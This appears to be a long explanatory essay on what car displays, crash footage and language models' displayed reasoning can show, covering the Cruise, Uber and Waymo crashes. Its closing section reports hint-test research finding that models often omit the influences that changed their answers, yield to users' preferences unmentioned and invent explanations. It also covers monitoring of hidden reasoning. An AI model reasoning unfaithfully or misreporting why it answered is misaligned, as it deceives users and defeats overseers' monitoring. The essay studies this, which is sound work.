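Elluswamy did not mention the customer's screen in the talk. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual describes the picture on the screen but not the network behind it. We can't tell from these sources whether the icons come from the driving network's own object outputs, a separate perception network, or both.

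The manual makes one claim linking the picture to the driving, which is that highlighted objects are "priorities" that the system is "actively controlling for". That would make a highlight more informative than an ordinary icon, but the manual doesn't explain how the software identifies these priorities when the driving network has no list of objects. It also warns that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account. The language around a 2021 version of the display was less cautious. InsideEVs reported that version under the name "mind of car" and described it as a way for occupants to see what the vehicle "sees".

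If the icons come from a separate network, the screen could show a pedestrian whom the driving network has missed. If they come from the driving network, a mismatch between the screen and the car's behavior is less likely, but the network could still detect the pedestrian and respond badly. In either case, the icon doesn't guarantee that the car will stop. A car might also brake for something the screen never shows, so overriding the braking because the road looks clear on the screen would be a mistake.

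### Comfort, awareness and calibrated trust

A display can affect people in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can make them feel safe and comfortable. It can improve their situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is around the car and what is likely to happen next. It can also help calibrate their trust, so that they rely on the car when it is right and not when it is wrong. To test calibration, researchers have to vary how well the car drives and check whether people's trust changes to match, which none of the experiments described here did.

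Situation awareness is also difficult to measure. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) describes two common methods. Researchers can pause a simulation and quiz people about the scene, or ask them afterwards to rate their own awareness. Petersen and colleagues used ratings because pausing would have interrupted the task. Someone who has been looking at an attractive display might feel well informed but fail the quiz.

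In the 2021 study, Colley and colleagues showed 32 people five videos of the same simulated drive, each about 50 seconds long, and used ratings of trust and awareness. One video had no visualization. The other four coloured in the road users that the car had detected, either on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, like the screens in current cars, or directly on the windscreen. Each type came in versions with and without road signs. The table gives the average ratings for three of the five videos.

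| Display | Trust | Self-rated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.29 | 16.25 |
| Tablet, with road signs | 4.65 | 16.94 |
| Windscreen, with road signs | 5.17 | 19.56 |

The windscreen display scored significantly higher than the tablet on both trust and awareness. It also scored significantly higher than no display on awareness, but its lead on trust narrowly missed statistical significance. The tablet's small advantage over no display could easily be chance, so the study is little evidence that the kind of screen now in cars makes people feel more trusting or better informed.

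In 2022, Colley and colleagues tested the stages of driving separately. They filmed a drive through the German city of Ulm and showed it online to 216 people, each of whom saw one of eight versions combining three layers of graphics. One layer coloured in the detected road users and signs, another showed what other people and vehicles would probably do next, and the third showed the car's planned path. Participants rated their trust, feelings of safety, awareness and mental effort.

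Participants liked the predictions least, and those who disliked the graphics also thought less of the car's abilities, although everyone had watched the same drive. Showing the planned path increased trust, according to a later paper by members of the same team. But the researchers had drawn the paths by hand and added them to the film with a video editor, so the paths contained no information about how well any real system could plan.

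### Why better-informed drivers waited longer

Petersen and colleagues tested spoken messages instead of a screen, and measured what drivers did as well as how they felt. Thirty people rode in a simulated automated car on a highway at 70 mph. They could earn points by finding letters on a touchscreen, but the car couldn't steer around stopped vehicles, so they had to take over when one blocked their lane.

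Each person drove under three conditions. In one, the car gave no messages, and in another, it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". In the third, it followed this announcement with either "Take control now" or "No action needed". With the longer message, drivers took control 9.9 seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, compared with 8.0 seconds with the short one. They also changed lanes closer to the vehicle, at 85 metres instead of about 130.

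This doesn't show that informing drivers makes them dangerously complacent, because drivers who heard nothing took over after 9.1 seconds, which was not significantly different from 9.9. A simpler explanation may be that drivers waited for the instruction "Take control now", which came about 9 seconds after the vehicle appeared, and then followed it. The short message came at about the same time, but drivers in that condition had, on average, already taken over before hearing it.

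The drivers' eye movements are better evidence of how much they relied on the car. They spent 18 per cent of the time looking at the road when there were no messages, and about 12 per cent with either kind of message. Both kinds also increased their self-reported trust, but only the fuller one raised their rating of how well they understood the situation, from 4.3 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Looking away was reasonable in this simulator, because the car announced every stopped vehicle. The experiment can't show whether drivers would have started watching the road again if the car had missed one.

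### When people learn about errors and uncertainty

A display that accurately shows what the car has registered will sometimes reveal the car's mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how passengers react when a car reveals such mistakes. Thirty-nine people took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each, while the car announced aloud what it had registered and why it was acting.

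On one ride, the announcements were vague, calling every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two, the announcements were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The car might announce a pedestrian as a cyclist, for example, or a green light as switched off. The researchers made sure these errors never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. The table gives passengers' average ratings out of seven.

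| Announcements | Felt safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when half of the announcements were wrong than when only one was. According to the paper's abstract, vague announcements also made people feel less safe, but the difference between 4.89 and 4.93 is tiny and not statistically significant. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) apparently reports part of the same experiment, since the sample and the average ranks for felt safety are identical. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence. The earlier paper also concludes that both styles of announcement made passengers feel better, but it could not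 establish this without a ride that had no announcements for comparison.

The vague ride illustrates how a display can reassure people without informing them. A car that calls everything a "vehicle" sounds the same whether or not it can tell a van from a motorbike, so passengers would presumably have felt just as safe in a car with far worse perception.

These measures recorded how comfortable passengers felt, not whether they were right to worry. The passengers had no reason to worry in the simulation, because the errors were harmless by design. But a passenger in a real car who learned that half of its announcements were wrong would have good reason to be suspicious. One participant reported feeling slightly anxious at the false explanations but safe in the vehicle, which seems a fair judgement of that ride.

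Researchers have also tried showing drivers how uncertain the car is, with conflicting results. A 2021 paper by Colley and colleagues compares two experiments from 2013. Beller and colleagues displayed a simple symbol when the automation reached its limits, and drivers reported more trust and better awareness. Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how well the car could continue driving itself, and drivers trusted it less. This is possibly because drivers who see a symbol only at the limits assume the car is coping the rest of the time, while bars constantly remind them that it might fail.

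Both displays helped drivers take over earlier, which may matter more than whether they liked the car. Lower trust is good if the car is about to fail but bad if it is driving well, and a single trust score for the whole drive can't distinguish these cases.

### A display tuned to win trust

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used a computer program to adjust the display to suit each person. They recruited 74 Americans for three days of simulated rides online. The display had 16 settings, which controlled what appeared on the windscreen and how large or transparent it was. After a ride, participants rated their trust, feelings of safety, mental effort and liking for the display, and the program used their answers to choose the settings for the next one.

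Some participants started with a display designed by experts or by themselves, and others started with one the program had tuned over many short rides. After the first day, the researchers randomly chose some people to have their display tuned once more on each remaining day and kept the others' displays unchanged. A separate group saw no display.

Among people whose displays kept changing, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Perceived safety hardly changed among those with frozen designs. Some of the improvement may have come from novelty or the pleasure of having a say in the design, and three days is too short to show whether the gains would last.

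Every measure in the study was subjective. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test safety, situation awareness or how well people took over driving, and that changes to the display could affect how closely people monitor the car. The procedure did not improve the car's driving. The program searched for the display that people rated most highly, and would have done the same if the car had been driving badly.

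## Crash footage and reconstructions shown to regulators

Officials who want to know why a self-driving car hit someone depend on the company that runs it, whereas a passenger can check the car's screen by looking out of the window. The company holds the camera recordings, the logs of what the software detected, predicted and ordered, and the tools to read them. It usually chooses which clip officials see first, where the clip stops and who explains it. Regulators can demand the remaining recordings and logs, but that takes days, and they may already have formed a view during a video call.

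### The Cruise crash and its clips

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

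The engineering firm Exponent took these figures from the car's logs. Its analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. First, the software lost track of the woman just before the impact and registered a collision with the side of the car, for which Cruise had programmed a pullover instead of an emergency stop. Second, the car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a place to stop. It halted only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent needed the logs to identify these causes because a recording could show only that the car moved off again.

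Cruise had usable footage within minutes and made several versions overnight.

| Clip | When Cruise had it | What it showed | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 9:32 p.m. | The Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the taxi, but not the dragging | Police |
| 21 seconds | 10:04 p.m. | The same events in slow motion | Journalists |
| 4 seconds | 1:06 a.m. | Only the Nissan hitting her | Apparently no regulator |
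| 12 seconds | 3:21 a.m. | The same events, ending before the taxi hit her | Apparently no regulator, though the agenda for one meeting linked to it |
| 45 seconds, nine cameras | 2:14 a.m., but staff learned of it at 6:28 | Everything, including the dragging | Regulators, with the problems described below |

In return for the 14-second clip, police let Cruise take the car back to its own premises instead of impounding it, which left Cruise in control of the full record.

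The short clips corrected early news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had not mentioned it. David Estrada, Cruise's head of government affairs, wanted to show officials the 4-second clip first to "establish clear fault of human driver". The executives who ordered these clips apparently did not yet know about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved again after stopping, and that he believed the woman had been underneath it.

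Senior leaders discussed this at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the company's public statement. Well into the afternoon, staff kept showing reporters the 21-second clip and telling them that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", although the stop lasted less than a tenth of a second.

### Four meetings in one day

On 3 October Wood presented the footage to four groups of officials. The plan was to describe the crash, play the 45-second video and wait for questions. Staff called this approach "the video speaks for itself".

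The first meeting was with an adviser to the mayor, who noticed that the car moved again but did not ask about it. The second was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In a preparatory call, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood prepared an answer about it but never had to give it. He was working from home on a poor connection, and the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two people recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and forgot to restart it. The NHTSA officials thanked Cruise and said the video was worth a thousand words. They found out about the dragging after Cruise sent them the file that afternoon.

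The disputed meeting is the third, with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the highway patrol. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the further movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the full video, but the officials may well have been unable to see the dragging. Some Cruise staff also remembered officials looking away in shock.

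The DMV's description makes it less likely that Wood showed the 12-second clip on the agenda, because that clip ended before the taxi hit anyone. The description would fit a full video that froze, and might fit the 14-second clip. Ten days later, when the DMV asked for more footage, Wood presented a nine-minute recording from six cameras. It left out the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and the second movement. A DMV official immediately objected that this was not what they had seen before, and asked for the nine-camera view.

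In the fourth meeting, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly. Cruise again did not mention the dragging, but a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved. Wood replayed the video up to six times, and the officials worked out that the woman had been under the car. Two Cruise employees who had not seen the video before also noticed the movement immediately, and one compared it to "a jolt of lightning".

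So the full video could inform people who had a clear view and time to replay it. Those conditions were hard to meet, since the dragging appeared in only one of the nine panes. The fire department had also freed the woman from under the car, so its officials may have been quicker to ask how she got there. A presenter who knew about the dragging, the most important fact, could have stated it in one sentence even over a poor connection.

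### Intent and penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and played it to city officials on the same day, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

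One person, however, recalled hearing that a participant in the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet". In his notes on the report, the software engineer Dan Luu reproduces a message that Fenrick sent soon after that meeting, in which she worried that "no regulator has really clued in" to the second movement. These reactions don't prove that anyone planned to mislead the DMV, but they show that at least one senior lawyer knew regulators had not understood, and nobody called the DMV to correct this.

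The law firm's judgment was also limited because it worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview any of the regulators. In the legal commentary *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith noted that the firm reported almost nothing about GM's own role. He thought Cruise had most clearly wronged the public, because it kept giving reporters an account it knew was incomplete.

Cruise and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's passenger services, disagree about a phone call on 3 October. Kong (2023), in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, swore that Cruise's Jose Alvarado told her the car had stopped immediately, and that he did not mention the dragging or offer her any video. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered the full video and she had declined. An internal comment from 10 October, before the dispute began,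 supports him. Either way, the commission had no video until 19 October.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, both because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Three financial penalties followed, which together came to about $2.1 million:

- Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000. A judge at the CPUC asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full details. Cruise eventually agreed to that sum, $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum allowed.
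- Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million. It also amended four crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. It admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

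The criminal case was about a written report, not the video. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, and Cruise's first report, filed on the afternoon of 3 October, left out the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the draft. Luu's notes list Fenrick among those who approved it, a few hours after she had called the second movement the biggest issue. A second report a week later also left out the dragging. The prosecutors accepted that technical trouble had kept the dragging off the screen in the NHTSA meeting, but that could not explain why a written form omitted it.

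The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's broad finding that nobody had set out to mislead regulators. It is more consistent with the narrower claim that Cruise did not plan to hide the end of the video in the meetings. An independent investigation might have settled more, but SFist (2024) reported that state regulators rejected calls for one. It also reported that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million, nearly four times the combined fines.

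### What the logs added

On the day of the suspension, Cruise published a blog post, which Kong attached to her declaration. In it, Cruise claimed that the taxi had responded to the woman in 460 milliseconds, "faster than most human drivers", and had then braked hard to reduce the impact. The car stops very quickly in the video, so a viewer could easily believe this.

According to Exponent's analysis of the logs, the car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her, and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph by the time it did. That reduced the energy of the impact by about 5 per cent. The car braked hard, but nearly all of the slowing came after it hit her.

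Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Its own figures seem to contradict this. It calculated that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the taxi had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. An alert driver might just have managed that too, since Exponent put the usual reaction time for an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds. But many drivers would not have realised that a collision in the next lane threatened theirs. Readers can't resolve the discrepancy because the published version blacks out whole pages of the analysis.

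The blog post also included a simulation of a Cruise car in the Nissan's place. The company wrote that the Cruise car would have avoided the woman altogether. According to Luu's notes, the chief operating officer told colleagues early on 3 October that the taxi had moved one or two car lengths after the collision. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, responded by suggesting such a simulation, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

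The simulation may well be correct, but it compares Cruise's software with the worst driver at the scene, at that driver's worst moment. Exponent made a comparison more relevant to the dragging. It judged that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### The dark road in Tempe

Even unedited footage can mislead viewers who assume that the car's sensors detected only what the camera recorded. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road. Police released dashcam footage three days later. In it, the road ahead looks almost black, and Herzberg appears in the headlights only a second or two before the impact. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had seen the footage before its release and told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash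 would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg came out of the shadows.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's logs and published its final report in November 2019. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking from that speed stops a car in about 30 metres, so the software had around four seconds to start braking.

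Uber's software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, classifying her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the category changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for a second to guard against false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

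The dashcam footage had almost no bearing on what the car could detect, since radar and lidar don't need daylight. It was also weak evidence of what a person could have seen. In its later work on the Cruise crash, Exponent declined to judge the lighting from the taxi's video because cameras and human eyes respond to light differently. Tempe police later concluded that the crash would have been avoidable if the safety driver had been watching the road. The inward-facing footage was more informative about this because it showed her looking down until just before the impact.

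### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that she had suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said this difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its technology.

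The statement does not describe the model, but some of it can be inferred from the speeds. Under steady braking, a car's braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 253 for the Waymo car (17² − 6²) and 93 for the modelled driver (17² − 14²). If both braked equally hard, the modelled driver had about a third as much road left when braking began. At 17 mph, that means reacting roughly a quarter to a third of a second later than the Waymo car, a believable advantage for a computer.

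Both started at 17 mph, however, so the comparison only measures how well each would have handled the emergency, not whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. With the same braking, and the girl appearing at the same distance, a Waymo car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, because stopping from 15 mph takes 15², or 225, which is less than the 253 that the Waymo car had available.

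The table applies the same calculation to the modelled human driver. The calculation does not account for a slower car also covering less road while its driver reacts, so the result is too high for 11 mph and too low for 25 mph.

| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, as reported | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Modelled driver, same speed | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Modelled driver who slows for the school | 11 mph | 5 mph at most |
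| Modelled driver at the speed limit | 25 mph | 23 mph or more |

Using the same approach speed for both therefore favours Waymo in a comparison with a driver who would have slowed down, and understates its advantage over one who drives at the limit. To choose between these comparisons, someone would need to measure how fast people drive on that street when parents are dropping off children.

Waymo's account did not mention a school, but the school was central to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a federal investigation five days after the crash. The agency noted that the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It planned to investigate whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions, how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, and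 what the car did after the impact. Even if the car reacted faster than a human would have, that would not show whether it had been cautious enough.

The NTSB also opened an investigation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but does not give the speed at impact. The girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was well below the 25-mph speed limit, but the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in under two seconds, so the logs should show whether it exceeded 15 mph inside the zone.

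NHTSA described the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB placed it in the queue. This slight difference could affect judgments about how much caution was warranted, because a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is a strong sign that children may be getting out. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it published these facts on 3 March 2026.

Waymo behaved much better than Cruise had. It contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash, and the NTSB's preliminary facts don't contradict its description of the collision. Its statement was misleading mainly because the company concluded too much from one event and one model. If the model is sound, the car reacted faster than an attentive person would have at the same speed. Showing that Waymo's cars injure fewer children than human drivers do would require comparing injury rates.

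### What footage can settle

Footage is good evidence of the order of events and of what hit what. The 14-second Cruise clip proved that the Nissan had hit the woman first, which nobody has seriously disputed since. Investigators can also estimate a vehicle's speed from how far it moves between frames, if they know the frame rate and can measure something in the picture for scale.

Outside recordings make it harder for a company to hide what its own clip leaves out. On the morning after the San Francisco crash, a Cruise engineer pointed out to colleagues that a bystander's video on social media showed where the taxi had finally stopped. Anyone who compared it with Cruise's clip of the impact could tell that the car had travelled several metres in between. In Santa Monica, the NTSB had footage from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car.

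Investigators need the logs to find out what the software detected and why it acted as it did, as both the Tempe and the San Francisco crashes show. To find out whether a person would have done better, they need a model with stated values for the driver's approach speed, reaction time and braking, so that others can change these values and see how much the answer depends on them. Investigators cannot recover either the logs or the model from the pictures.

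Footage of a crash also doesn't show how often such crashes happen. On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". It was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But one injury in five million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. The record was too short to show that such injuries were extremely rare, and every car in the fleet had the same collision software.

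## What displayed reasoning and pictures of a model's internals can show

Investigators could work out why the cars in Tempe and San Francisco acted as they did because separate code had logged what the driving software detected and decided. The closest thing to such a log that most users of a language model can see is its chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering. But the model writes these steps the same way it writes the answer, one word after another, so they can leave out things that influenced the answer and include things that did not. In most products, users also don't see the original text of these steps.

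### From the chain of thought to the screen

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model tries approaches and checks results in writing before it writes the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, this reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so someone who saw only the answer would see about 14 per cent of what the model wrote.

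The provider may then have the reasoning condensed into a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains that a second model writes the company's summaries and that the model that did the reasoning never receives them. The second model therefore chooses both what to include and how to word it. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas", but a reader can't tell from a summary what the second model treated as unimportant.

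Finally, the interface shows the summary, part of it or nothing. The model may have reasoned even if the panel is empty. On many of Anthropic's models, the default setting returns an empty field even when the model has reasoned at length and the customer pays for every token. A fault can have the same effect. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone investigating a complaint confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing on several models. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, and this is a better sign than the panel of whether the model reasoned.

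### What the companies show, and why

OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its reasoning models since it introduced the first one, o1, in September 2024. It said at the time that it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. This monitoring would work only if OpenAI did not train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy or please users, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unpolished text that resulted. It also gave competitive advantage as a reason.

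The monitoring argument for hiding a model's raw reasoning is a serious one. If a company trained its models to write reasoning that customers liked to read, the text would become a worse guide to what the models were doing. Hiding the raw text may therefore keep it more informative for the company's own staff, but the public then has to trust those staff to read it.

According to OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-5.5, developers get a summary of the model's reasoning only if they ask for one, and some must verify their organisation first. OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries of the reasoning of the older models o3 and o4-mini "for safety". It allows access to the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*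 that the models it runs on its own servers will not offer this "for the time being". OpenAI evidently judged the risk of showing raw reasoning acceptable for gpt-oss.

Anthropic was more open at first. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models released in May returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic said that only about 5 per cent of thought processes were long enough to need condensing, so the change initially made little difference to most people. Now no setting returns the raw text. On Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is also hidden unless a developer asks for it, mainly so that the answer arrives sooner.

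Anthropic says it withholds the raw text of its models' reasoning to prevent misuse. Its support article *Preserved thinking* describes the main kind, illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. Anthropic argues that the copy can gain the original model's abilities without the safeguards that make the original harder to use for cyberattacks or weapons development. Reasoning can also contain private information.

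Google made a similar change in May 2025, when it replaced the raw reasoning that developers could read in its Gemini 2.5 models with "thought summaries".

Distillation is both a safety problem and a commercial one, so outsiders can't tell from the policies which concern matters more to the companies. They lose the same evidence either way. They can still study raw reasoning in open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, but their findings may not apply to the hidden reasoning in other companies' products.

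### How a hint test works

Faithfulness is how well displayed reasoning describes what produced the answer. Researchers measure it by planting a known influence and checking whether the text mentions it. Just reading the reasoning isn't enough, because an unfaithful explanation can still be sensible.

Suppose researchers ask a model which planet has the shortest day, with the options (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter and (D) Saturn. The model answers C, which is correct. The researchers then ask again, adding the sentence "A professor told me the answer is D." The model now writes that Saturn is a gas giant, that gas giants spin quickly, and that the answer is therefore D. Each step before the conclusion is true, but the reasoning does not mention the professor's opinion, which is the only difference between the two prompts.

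| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Does the reasoning mention the hint? | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | Either | The hint did not change the answer, so the pair says little about faithfulness |
| C | D | Yes | The reasoning reported the influence |
| C | D | No | The reasoning probably left the influence out |

The last row includes the word "probably" because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose researchers try 100 such questions and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40, mentioning the hint on 9 of them. The raw faithfulness score is 9 out of 40, or 22.5 per cent. If repeated runs without hints show that the model would have switched to those answers on 4 questions anyway, the hint caused only about 36 of the switches, and the corrected score is 9 out of 36, or 25 per cent.

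The test checks for only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model fails to mention a known influence on its answer. A model that mentioned every planted hint could still misreport everything else about how it reached its answer.

### What hint tests have found

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and both displayed their raw reasoning, so a summariser could not have removed any mention of the hints. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, adds that the models were more likely to follow a hint when it was correct. Some hints may therefore have helped a model recognise the right answer rather than misled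 it, but the model should still have mentioned them in its reasoning.

A reader can use these rates to calculate how much less likely an influence is when the reasoning does not mention it. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not determine an answer, and that the reasoning never reports an influence that isn't there. At a 25 per cent disclosure rate, finding no mention multiplies the odds of an influence by 0.75, which lowers its probability from 50 per cent to 43. At a 39 per cent rate, the probability falls to 38. Under the same assumptions, a mention would establish the influence, so displayed reasoning is much better at revealing an influence than at ruling one out.

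A summary can only weaken this evidence further, unless it adds something that was not in the raw text. If the summary kept four out of five disclosures, a 25 per cent disclosure rate in the raw text would fall to 20 per cent in the displayed version.

A larger study, posted in January 2026, covered 11 leading models and over 9,000 test cases. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but they acknowledged noticing them when asked directly. The researchers concluded that the models see influential information and choose not to report it. The evidence doesn't establish that the models choose not to report it, because a model that still has the question in front of it can find the hint by rereading. Its acknowledgement shows that it could see the hint, but not necessarily that it had knowingly left out an influence on its answer.

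The same study tested two remedies. Telling models that someone was watching made no difference. Requiring them to report hints led them to do so, but they also reported hints that did not exist, and their accuracy fell. The reasoning above about mentions no longer works for such a model, because the hint it mentions might not exist. Hints that appealed to the user's preferences were the most worrying, since models followed them most often and reported them least. A user who reveals which answer she wants may therefore get it, along with reasoning that never mentions her preference.

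In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted short synthetic passages into the reasoning of three models, instead of into the question, and checked whether the answers changed. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably altered the answers, which is good evidence that the reasoning text affects what a model answers. But when asked to explain the changed answers, the models usually gave unrelated reasons. For the most extreme insertions, they failed to disclose the influence in over 90 per cent of cases.

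How much this reveals about honesty depends partly on what the models could still see when they had to explain themselves. In a conversation with one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, the software discards the reasoning after each turn, so the model would have to guess why it gave its earlier answer, much as an outsider would. Hao and colleagues also found strong activity along internal directions associated with flattery and deception while the models made up explanations, and took this as a sign of a systematic pattern. This evidence is suggestive, but its strength depends on whether those directions actually represent flattery and deception.

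Whatever the cause, the reasons a model gives a reader after the fact may have little to do with the reasoning that changed its answer.

### When the text has to carry the work

Hint tests mostly use questions that a model can answer without writing much down. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a problem needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens. The text is then part of the calculation, and a reader can see at least some of what the calculation used.

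Anthropic's documentation includes a small example. The model has to find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462, and the displayed reasoning goes as follows:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each line uses the remainder from the line before, so an error in the first would normally spoil the rest. Readers can check the arithmetic themselves, and it proves that the answer is 21. But displayed steps can show that an answer is right without showing how the model reached it. The proof would be equally good if the model had guessed 21 first and filled in the lines afterwards. The user here also sees only a summary, which may not match what the model wrote.

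OpenAI's guide has a sample at the other extreme, in which the question is the capital of France. The reasoning summary identifies the capital as Paris and mentions possibly adding "just a hint of that charm" for which the city is known. The answer is a single plain sentence. None of the displayed reasoning was needed to produce it, and the idea of adding charm had no visible effect.

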